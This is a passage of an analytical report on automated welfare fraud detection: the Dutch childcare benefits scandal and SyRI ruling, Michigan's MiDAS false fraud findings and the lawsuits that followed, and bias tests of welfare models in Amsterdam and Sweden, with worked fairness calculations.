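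Investigations into organised fraud caused separate harm. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team called CAF, which mostly investigated childcare organisations and often drew in the parents who used them. Its staff searched the benefits database by hand. In 2014, after tips about fraud, Toeslagen pulled the records of every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality, 6,074 of whom had claimed childcare benefit, and did much the same for Bulgarians. These searches included people who also had Dutch nationality, whom the model treated like any other Dutch citizen.

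The number of referrals gives a rough limit on the model's share of the harm. Toeslagen used the model for about 80 months, from April 2013 to November 2019. At 100 childcare claims a month, that makes about 8,000 referrals. Even if each had concerned a different parent whom the government later recognised as a victim, the model would account for less than a fifth of the 43,000 recognised victims. The true share could be somewhat higher because the monthly number varied with staffing, but many referrals must also have ended without harm.

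Van Huffelen noted that people like those in the model's top 1,000 are also clearly represented among the victims. They may have become victims without being selected by the model, because a single parent on a low income with several children in childcare received a large benefit and so faced a large debt if Toeslagen reclaimed it for any reason.

### Why parents kept losing their appeals

Parents could object to Toeslagen's decisions and then go to court, and many did. But until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law. Parents could still lose after showing that they had used the childcare, paid nearly all the fees and made an honest mistake, because none of that changed the amount the law was thought to require them to repay.

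The courts were also unlikely to discover the model. Appeals dealt with the reason for stopping the benefit, such as a missing receipt, while the parent's nationality had affected only who was checked in the first place. A judge could examine the decision closely without learning that foreign parents had been more likely to be checked.

Toeslagen lost evidence and sometimes took a long time to handle cases. By November 2019 it had so many unresolved objections and complaints that it reassigned the staff who had been checking the model's referrals to deal with them, and so it stopped using the model. Managers formally shut the model down in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law.

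### How the scandal came out

Official bodies had noticed parts of the problem early. In 2012 the data protection authority advised the government to stop keeping unnecessary records of dual nationality. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the model's nationality indicator in 2013, but after Toeslagen explained it, he concluded that the rules were not discriminatory by design, though they could be in practice.

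Lawyers and parents made more progress by focusing on one group of cases. Eva González Pérez represented families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven that CAF had investigated. In August 2017 the ombudsman found that Toeslagen had been disproportionately harsh on 232 families. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws then uncovered more cases, while members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept questioning ministers.

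The data protection authority had begun its own investigation after a tip in April 2017. That July the tax authority wrongly told the regulator that it held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of Toeslagen corrected the statement in April 2019.

The parliamentary inquiry's December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed parliament and the courts as well as the officials. The public still knew little about the model. Van Huffelen gave her account of it eleven months later, after Leijten had asked for the system to be made public. With the account, Van Huffelen released more than 70 documents, but she could not promise that they were complete because staff had not kept most of them in the central archives.

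### Who answered for it

Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the inquiry's findings on 15 January 2021. An election was already due two months later, and Rutte led the next government. The finance ministry had reported its own tax authority to prosecutors in 2020, who decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation, so no criminal court examined what individual officials had done.

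The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) divides the total into €750,000 for keeping Dutch citizens' second nationalities on file, €1 million for using nationality as an indicator in the model, and €1 million for using nationality to search for organised fraud. The regulator found all three uses of the data unnecessary and the last two discriminatory.

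Its reasoning on the model was fairly narrow. Toeslagen had to know an applicant's nationality, because foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But recording only whether someone was Dutch could not show whether a foreign applicant lived there lawfully. Toeslagen could have used an indicator for whether an applicant was Dutch, an EU national registered with a Dutch municipality, or the holder of a valid residence permit. That would have related to entitlement, and lawful foreign residents would not have scored higher for being foreign.

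The usual maximum for each of these breaches was €750,000. The regulator exceeded it for the two discriminatory uses, and it also held the tax authority's false statements against the minister. But the fine came out of public money and went to a state collection agency, so it was mostly a formal finding of fault. In April 2022, the regulator fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over FSV, a register of suspected fraud. The authorities had already conceded, in a document on 1848.nl, that events around FSV showed parts of the tax authority's risk selection broke the rules.

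### Compensation in 2026

Victims have received far more than the British parents whose Child Benefit HMRC suspended. Each recognised parent gets back the money that Toeslagen wrongly took and receives at least €30,000 in total, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). The average after a full assessment is more than €40,000. For 43,000 parents, the total is at least €1.7 billion, excluding the cost of clearing debts, supporting children, compensating further losses and running the scheme.

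By February 2026 every recognised parent had been through the assessment, though about 7,400 had objected to the result. The longest delays affect people whose losses, such as a home or a job, exceed the standard payment. By March about 19,000 parents had applied for compensation for these additional losses, and 3,300 had received it. Around 9,000 were waiting for a committee that assesses each person's actual losses, and the committee would have needed another 15 years to reach them all.

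The government asked those parents to switch to one of two quicker routes that pay standard amounts. One is an online service, MijnHerstel, and the other is a foundation, SGH, where parents tell their story to someone before the foundation calculates their loss. A parent whose losses do not fit the standard amounts can later ask for an individual calculation, but the result may be lower because this involves a closer check of what the reclaim caused.

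Four out of five parents choose SGH, although it is slower, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. The foundation completes about 300 claims a month and would need to complete at least 675 a month to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. If it stays at 300, roughly 5,600 parents will still be waiting then. In September 2026, Moinat (2026) put the wait before SGH starts on a claim at 180 days in the parliamentary questions *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*. The following month, the government proposed a law to clarify the steps and deadlines for municipal support for parents, according to Enneking's (2026) *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*.

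Children of victims receive fixed payments of up to €10,000. Dagelijkse Standaard reports that a court in The Hague held the state liable for the actual losses of three children of the mother described above. The court found that officials had paid too little attention to the children's interests, but it called the case exceptional, so other children will have to prove their own cases.

Toeslagen stopped all intensive checks in 2020 and began to bring them back in stages from 2025. The government cannot say how much it loses to fraud and error, and Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026) reports that the pause in checks is one reason. The same article reports 576,000 large reclaims across all Dutch benefits in 2024, years after the model was no longer in use. Paying benefits in advance on estimated income creates debts whether people or a model choose which claims to check. The government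 now plans to pay childcare providers directly.

### The SyRI judgment

While the childcare scandal was still unfolding, a Dutch court struck down the law behind SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a different system for finding welfare fraud. SyRI combined records from several public bodies, including the tax authority, municipalities and benefit agencies. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes in detail how it worked.

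The bodies taking part in a project first agreed on a set of risk indicators. They sent their data to the Information Bureau, which replaced names and addresses with codes and compared the records with the indicators. It then restored the identities in suspicious cases and passed those cases to the social affairs ministry for further analysis. The ministry could send the results to the participating bodies as risk notifications.

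The government gave a few examples of SyRI's indicators, such as a bank balance that rises sharply within a year. These examples look like written rules, but the government kept the actual indicators and the algorithm secret, even from parliament, because it said fraudsters could use them. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether SyRI used machine learning.

Six organisations, including a large trade union and the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, took the state to court. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so the court had to decide whether the interference was justified. Under Article 8, an interference must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate purpose and be necessary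 in a democratic society.

The court accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a legitimate purpose and that the state could reasonably use new technology for it. But it ruled against the law because the law did not strike a fair balance between that purpose and people's privacy. The law allowed agencies to combine 17 categories of data with too few safeguards. The state told the judges no more about the indicators or the algorithm than it had told the public, so the judges could not check how the system worked. The law also did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data. The court also saw a risk of unintended discrimination, because agencies had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods.

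The claimants in this case could challenge the system as a whole without showing that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, whereas each childcare parent had to contest a particular repayment bill. The state's secrecy would have made an individual error very hard to prove, but here it became a reason to strike down the legislation.

Still, the judgment had limited reach. It came from a court of first instance, and the government did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the issue. The court rejected the claimants' other arguments and ruled only on the SyRI legislation. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (who helps edit a journal published by one of the claimants) conclude that one can infer little from the ruling about the legality of automated fraud detection in general. A public body could still use such a system under a law with better safeguards. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer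 model for welfare applications.

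## Michigan's automated fraud findings and its contractors

From October 2013 to August 2015, software at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency could issue a fraud accusation, impose a fine and start collecting the money before any official had looked at the case. Dutch officials, by contrast, looked at the claims that the tax authority's model selected.

The software was called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that MiDAS cost $47 million and that the agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators, when it adopted the system.

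*Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in December 2020, describes MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS was a rule-based system that followed "logic trees", branching rules that the agency supplied, and it did not learn from past cases. Anyone who read the rules could have seen their flaws. The lawsuits over MiDAS tested whether the companies that supply such a system share responsibility for its errors, a question that also arises with trained models.

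### From a discrepancy to a fine

MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen online correspondence and 14 if they used the post. MiDAS had no way to assess intent, which separates fraud from an honest error. If no answer came in time, the rules treated the claimant as having lied on purpose. Claimants who answered could also be found to have committed fraud, because some of the multiple-choice options led to that finding even if the claimant also wrote that the mistake was unintentional.

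Many of the discrepancies were not real either. Benefits depend on weekly earnings, but MiDAS could spread a person's quarterly pay evenly across the weeks. If a man earns $600 a week for six weeks and then loses his job, averaging his $3,600 over the quarter's 13 weeks gives about $277 a week, so he appears to have been working during the seven weeks when he truthfully reported no income. Australia's Robodebt made much the same mistake with annual pay.

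Something like this seems to have happened to Khadija Cole, one of the people who later sued. The agency found that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks and that it had overpaid her by exactly $362 each week. It demanded that she repay the total of $4,706 and pay a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824.

Claimants then received two notices with the same title and form number. One gave the reason for the overpayment and the other accused the claimant of misleading the agency, but neither explained why the agency thought the error was deliberate. Anyone who didn't appeal within 30 days got a demand for payment. If they still didn't pay, MiDAS arranged for the tax authorities to hand over their refunds, and the agency could then garnish their wages.

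Many people missed the deadline because they had stopped claiming benefits long before. According to Gilman, MiDAS searched up to six years of old records and posted its questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer had any reason to open. The court record shows that the agency emailed several of the plaintiffs, although Gilman writes that it sent no emails telling people to check their accounts. One plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, said that the generic email gave no sign that anything important was waiting.

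### How many findings were wrong

Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) gives the agency's estimate that computer errors caused about 40,000 people to be wrongly accused. Gilman uses "over 40,000" for everyone accused, rightly or wrongly. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives a larger count of 53,633 cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives more than 20,000 cases that the computer decided alone and roughly 28,000 in which staff had some part, which add up to about 48,000.

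The totals probably differ partly because some are counts of people and others are counts of cases. One plaintiff had three findings against her and another had four. The 48,000 is also a rough sum of two rounded figures.

The agency reviewed its findings in stages, and the well-known 93% error rate comes from the first stage. That rate covers only cases that the computer handled alone, according to FOX 17's *Michigan reviews, overturns more unemployment fraud cases* (2017). The first row of the table gives the underlying counts, which Bridge Michigan reports from data released by Congressman Sander Levin. The final totals come from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

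| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud not upheld | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Completed review, August 2017 | over 62,000 | about 44,000 | 70% |

A 93% error rate across all 53,633 cases would give about 50,000 wrong findings. Applying 93% only to the cases in the first review and 47.5% to the rest gives about 36,000, which is closer to the agency's estimate of 40,000. The completed review covered more cases than either calculation. Some people wrongly found to have committed fraud were still not owed the money, because they had been overpaid through an honest mistake.

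The error rate was about half as high when staff took part, but that doesn't show that their involvement caused the difference. The agency did not assign cases at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. "Some staff involvement" could also mean very little. In Cole's cases, employees opened the files, and the computer then moved each one from awaiting a decision to closed within seconds. Even when officials decided cases themselves, they used the same logic trees, under which an unanswered questionnaire led to a finding of fraud. The agency had averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the staff-involved cases it had reversed by May 2017.

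### Suing the agency

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. By then, a group of claimants had sued its officials in federal court. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a settlement that made the change binding. The agency also agreed to suspend collection and review its earlier findings. Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer.

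That settlement did not compensate people for the harm they had suffered. Grant Bauserman sought damages in a state court for himself and others in his position. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It declared its findings void that September and later returned his money.

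The agency argued that Bauserman had sued too late and that unemployment law already gave him a remedy. A state appeals court accepted the first argument in 2017. Two years later the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six-month limit for suing ran from the day the state first took someone's property. The ruling let Bauserman's claim proceed but ended the claim of another man who had sued with him.

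In July 2022 the same court ruled, by four votes to three, that people can claim damages from the state for violations of Michigan's constitution. They cannot do so if the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The majority found that neither exception applied, because an appeal about someone's benefits could not compensate them for the state's failure to give them notice and a hearing. Two of the dissenters argued that only the legislature could create a right to damages. The ruling let the case go ahead without deciding whether the claimants' allegations were true.

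The state settled for $20 million that October. The legislature had set the money aside a month earlier, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), so taxpayers bore the cost. The settlement covered only people who had made payments or lost tax refunds without a chance to be heard. Their first loss also had to fall on or after a certain date, Michigan Public (2022) reported. The judge who gave final approval in January 2024 praised it as a full settlement or better for everyone the lawyers could represent, given the limits the Supreme Court had set. A later Michigan Public report mentions 3,000 people, apparently the number who qualified. If so, they would receive an average of about $6,700 each before legal fees, and most of those wrongly accused would receive nothing.

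Gilman describes another class action over repayments that the agency collected before resolving people's appeals. The parties agreed to a $55 million settlement, which was still awaiting approval in April 2025.

### Suing the officials and suppliers

Cahoo and others brought a separate federal case in 2017 against nineteen agency staff and three contractors, under a federal law that allows people to sue those who violate their constitutional rights while acting with a state's authority. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, allowed one claim to continue, which alleged that the defendants had taken property without due process. At that stage, the court assumed that the claimants' allegations were true, including that no human took part in the findings.

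Two contractors were still in the case at the end of 2020. FAST Enterprises had built MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, had advised the agency and managed the project. The contractors argued that officials had decided at least four of the five claimants' cases, so automation had not harmed those claimants. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Kristen Mendyk, but according to the system's log, the computer completed several steps within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In another claimant's file, officials' names appeared beside nearly every step. The judge held that it made no difference whether officials or the computer had decided the cases, because both were applying rules that required a finding of fraud when someone didn't reply.

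The suppliers' stronger argument was that the agency had made all the important choices. In its 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected this as a reason to end the case before trial. A company can be one of several causes of an injury, and it can be liable for an agency's foreseeable later actions. CSG had recommended spreading income across weeks. FAST had built a system that gave people little chance to respond before they lost money, although the judge thought FAST might have had only minimal control over the policies.

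FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, at a time when the law did not forbid automatic findings. The judge replied that this defence protects people who rely on the law as it stands. Michigan law, the judge said, already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, and a computer program was not a representative.

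These rulings meant only that a jury could have found the suppliers liable, and no jury ever considered the question. The judge refused to let the claimants represent everyone MiDAS had accused, which left a handful of individual claims. FAST and CSG settled in 2024, one for $120,000 and the other for $60,000, according to Gilman. The two settlements total about 0.4% of what MiDAS cost.

The officials paid no damages. The district judge dismissed the claims against three of them because they had not helped to shape the policies or forms. One of the three had run a collections unit whose staff told callers with questions about appeals to hang up and call a different number. The remaining defendants were Sharon Moffett-Massey, who ran the agency from April 2014, and Stephen Geskey, who headed its policy unit. Geskey testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that the agency had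 ignored him. The US Department of Labor warned Moffett-Massey in September 2015 that an automated system could not make fraud findings. She had already switched the feature off but replied that the regulations contained no such limit.

Both relied on qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. The Sixth Circuit ruled in their favour in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), with one judge dissenting in part. The evidence showed that the four remaining claimants had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them. The agency had sent them notices and offered appeals months or years before it took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was unlawful. The court did not decide whether the notices were adequate.

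The reasoning follows from the immunity rule, but it has the awkward effect that people who say they never saw the notices had a weaker case because the agency took so long to collect. The rule also makes the first officials to automate a decision the hardest to hold liable, since there are unlikely to be earlier cases like theirs.

### What the contracts divided

FAST's 2011 contract required it to design and configure the software, train staff and produce templates for the letters. FAST also promised that the templates would meet federal and state rules on delivery. The agency supplied the logic trees and had the final say over them. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees had helped write the forms.

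CSG advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. It also helped write the tender, which specified a system that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". But for fraud, CSG advised that MiDAS should only recommend a decision for an examiner to review. Accepting the recommendation would still have been easier than rejecting it, because an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also wanted the questionnaire to make clear that it concerned fraud and to include the facts and sums involved, but the agency left those changes out.

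This division let each party blame another's decision. The most practical remedy is to make one named official responsible for approving the rules and the letters together, because the harm depended on both. A clear questionnaire might have prompted more people to reply, and a less drastic rule would have done less harm to those who didn't.

Michigan's agency knew its own rules, so secrecy was not the main obstacle there. Secrecy would be a bigger problem with a trained model from an outside company. Gilman argues that the public can't find out how such systems work because suppliers claim trade secrecy and agencies don't know what they are buying. An agency that doesn't know which facts a model uses can't explain a score to the person it affects, even though the agency has to defend the decision.

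Some American governments now ask suppliers to describe their own products. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions on topics such as a system's data, testing and intended use. The GovAI Coalition, a group of over 600 public bodies, publishes completed forms. The researchers interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies, took part in the coalition's work for some months, and had two experts review 39 completed forms.

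Kuehnert and colleagues found that suppliers' answers on the forms often lacked the detail about design, testing and oversight that a buyer would need. Public bodies wanted to use the forms to check risks, but suppliers often treated them as marketing or a low-risk formality. Suppliers also worried about legal exposure and helping competitors, and had little to gain from answering frankly. The coalition mainly checks whether forms are complete, not whether they are accurate. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful for starting a conversation, provided buyers follow up with tests or an outside evaluation.

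There were few interviews, and most of the evidence comes from organisations that chose to take part, so suppliers elsewhere may disclose even less. A form that FAST filled in candidly would not have exposed the worst fault in MiDAS unless it had included the agency's own rules. Buyers need to test the finished system, with their own settings and letters, before using it on anyone.

### Who gains from a refusal

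Michigan's agency had a financial stake in its fraud findings. MIRS reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. Penalties collected in error added to the fund just as valid ones did, though this doesn't prove that officials wanted false findings. Some of the $20.8 million that the agency refunded in 2017 came from the same fund.

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays some contractors a share of the spending that their reviews prevent. Under a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which began in six states in January 2026, these technology companies use AI and other tools to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments.

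The government argues that some treatments, such as skin substitutes and knee surgery for arthritis, are prone to overuse or fraud, and that unnecessary treatment can harm patients as well as waste money. Licensed clinicians must make any decision to refuse, and the companies' pay also depends on measures of quality.

Whether those safeguards are enough depends on how often someone overturns a wrong refusal. In a hypothetical contract, a company keeps 10% of the savings from refusing a $5,000 treatment and loses that share if the refusal is overturned. If one wrong refusal in ten is overturned, each wrong refusal earns the company $450 on average. A penalty that applied only to overturned refusals would have to be $4,500 to cancel that gain, and it would have to be higher still if fewer people appealed. A flat fee for each review would remove the incentive to refuse, but it would also give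 the company less reason to look hard for waste.

### Michigan's new tool for food assistance

Michigan now uses AI to check cases under SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, before the state pays. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* describes March 2026 testimony to state senators by David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department. Knezek said the tool had checked 17,500 cases in three months, far more than staff could check in a year, and had caught over $150,000 of "potential payment errors" in about 1,500 case reads.

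That is roughly $100 for each of the 1,500. The figure would be more useful if the department also reported how many of the potential errors were real, and how many of those were underpayments. MiDAS also identified many potential overpayments.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan has requested records about the tool. It wants evidence that the tool works, and asks whether the tool makes more mistakes with complicated applications or with people whose first language isn't English. It also asks whether the state obtained the required federal approval. ACLU attorney Phil Mayer is concerned that the state has an incentive to refuse benefits wrongly.

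President Trump's 2025 tax and spending law gives Michigan good reason to check SNAP payments more carefully. The federal government usually pays for SNAP benefits, but the law will require states with payment error rates above 6% to cover up to 15% of the cost. Michigan's rate was nearly 10% last year. A 15% share would cost the state $150 million for every $1 billion in benefits.

The federal rate counts overpayments and underpayments to households that receive SNAP. A separate measure covers eligible families whom the state turns away. If staff refuse an application because of a doubtful flag, they avoid the risk of an overpayment, and a mistaken refusal doesn't raise the rate that determines the state's bill. An agency could check whether this was happening by reviewing a random sample of the refusals that followed a flag.

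## Bias tests of welfare models in Amsterdam and Sweden

Amsterdam spent about four years on a machine learning model to screen welfare applications. It tested the model for bias several times and dropped it in November 2023, after a trial on real applicants. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, began scoring benefit claimants in 2013 and refused to release its fairness results. Journalists tested one of its models using data from another public body.

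### How Amsterdam screened applications

Caseworkers in Amsterdam look through each welfare application and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city designed its model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

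Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that scores a case mostly by adding up separate contributions from each fact about it, so staff can see what raised the score. It used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. It also dropped age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory committee that included benefit recipients. In March 2022, the council still asked the city to abandon the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

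The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the official description in the Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer then judged whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third official made the decision.

### The people missing from the archive

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, which left out anyone caseworkers had never referred. The labels were therefore selective, as in the example of Maria's agency, and the model could repeat the caseworkers' oversights and prejudices. Amsterdam also admitted that staff could disagree about which cases were "investigation-worthy", the label the model learned to predict.

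The missing people also affect what a score means. In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigative newsroom reports that more than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. Suppose the scores were accurate for an archive in which exactly half the cases deserved investigation. A score of 0.56 would then mean odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of ordinary applications deserve investigation, the odds for the same score are much lower:

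1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

That is a probability of about 9%. An application would need a score of about 0.93 to have an even chance of deserving investigation. The calculation assumes that the archive's good and bad applications resemble those in the ordinary intake, which is doubtful because caseworkers picked the archived ones. The city could have used a random sample of applications to find the true rate and set a better threshold.

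### Three measures of fairness

To test for bias, the city had to decide what equal treatment meant. Equal selection rates mean that the model flags the same share of each group. Equal false-positive rates mean that people with sound claims are equally likely to receive a flag, whichever group they belong to. Equal precision means that the same share of flagged people in each group has something wrong with their claim. (The DWP's two ratios for Universal Credit advances compare selection rates and precision.)

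A model that flags any sound claims cannot meet all three standards if the groups have different base rates. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims with an error | 200 | 600 |
| Sound claims | 800 | 400 |
| Flagged correctly | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged wrongly | 20 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
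| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 5% |

The model flags 100 people in each group and is wrong about 20 of them. But group B has half as many people with sound claims, so each of them is twice as likely to face a mistaken investigation. The agency could remove that difference by wrongly flagging 10 people in group B instead of 20. It would then have to flag fewer people there, which changes the selection rate, or replace the 10 with correct flags, which changes the precision. Write s for the selection rate, p for precision and π for the base rate:

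false-positive rate = s(1 − p) / (1 − π)

If s and p are the same in both groups but π differs, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless the model produces no false positives.

Lighthouse Reports published the results of Amsterdam's first model for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
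| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on selection and false positives, but Dutch applicants fared worse on precision because flags against them were wrong more often. The rates imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation. Those shares are close to the training archive's and far above 7%, so the rates are probably a poor guide to how many ordinary applicants the model would flag.

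The city chose to equalise the measure in the last row, which is the same as the wrong referrals per 1,000 requests calculated earlier for the DWP's model. It reasoned that an unfounded investigation does harm and that every group should bear an equal share of that harm. The measure is also practical because an agency can calculate it by checking only the people it flags, whereas a false-positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged claims are sound. But even when the measure is equal across groups, people with sound claims can face different risks of being flagged. In the invented example, the model wrongly flags 2% of each group, but a person with a sound claim is twice as likely to be flagged in group B as in group A.

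### Reweighting and the live pilot

For its first bias test, Amsterdam ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Men received 14% more wrong flags than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to be wrong about women and Dutch nationals.

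Amsterdam tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western applicants. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the data between nationality and deserving investigation, so characteristics correlated with nationality became less useful for predicting which cases deserved it.

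On the test data, the corrected model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. However, the gap in precision grew, and parents, who were already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, fared even worse. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against a smaller group such as migrant women. Full equality on all three measures is mathematically impossible, but a model that is poor on every measure could still improve on all of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in concluding that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

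The city then used Smart Check on almost 1,600 live applications in spring and summer 2023. This time the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, with about the same success rate. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which fits the calculation above. A higher threshold would have meant fewer investigations, but it would not necessarily have removed the difference between groups.

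The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It says the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, which shows more investigations with the same success rate and therefore more unfounded ones.

The pilot's results on bias, however, may be better described as inconclusive. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, a gap of 22%. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men, chance would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. With twice as many wrong flags, chance would produce a gap of at least 22% about one time in twenty. A pilot of this size could show that the correction had not clearly worked, but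 it could not reliably measure the remaining bias.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure that it had prevented discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. Stopping was reasonable, since the model found errors no more reliably than caseworkers did and so offered little benefit to justify the risk. But the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose choices it had also found to be biased. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center.

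Amsterdam was unusually open with the journalists and gave them several versions of the model, but data protection law prevented it from sharing individual applicants' records. Reporters wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the records and sent back the totals. This let Lighthouse Reports compare the model before and after reweighting and trace where the bias changed. Lighthouse found no sign that officials had altered the figures, though it could not rule that out. The city could not reproduce some of its own earlier results.

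### The Swedish data

Försäkringskassan's model scored parents who claimed temporary parental allowance, which compensates people who miss work to care for a sick child. The highest scores automatically led to an investigation. From 2021, the agency refused repeated requests for information about its models. As an experiment, the reporters once asked for figures the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it refused those too.

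*How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* explains how Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* got a dataset that Försäkringskassan had withheld. ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency, had concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally. The reporters asked ISF for the data behind its report, and ISF released it.

The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 and included the results of those investigations. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The random cases provided an estimate of how often people in each group made mistakes, whether or not they were suspected, which Amsterdam's archive lacked. With that estimate, Lighthouse Reports could work out approximate false-positive rates for all 977,730 applicants.

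Each ratio in the table divides the rate for the first group by the rate for the second.

| Groups compared | Selection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign / Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree / degree | 3.31 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below / above median | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

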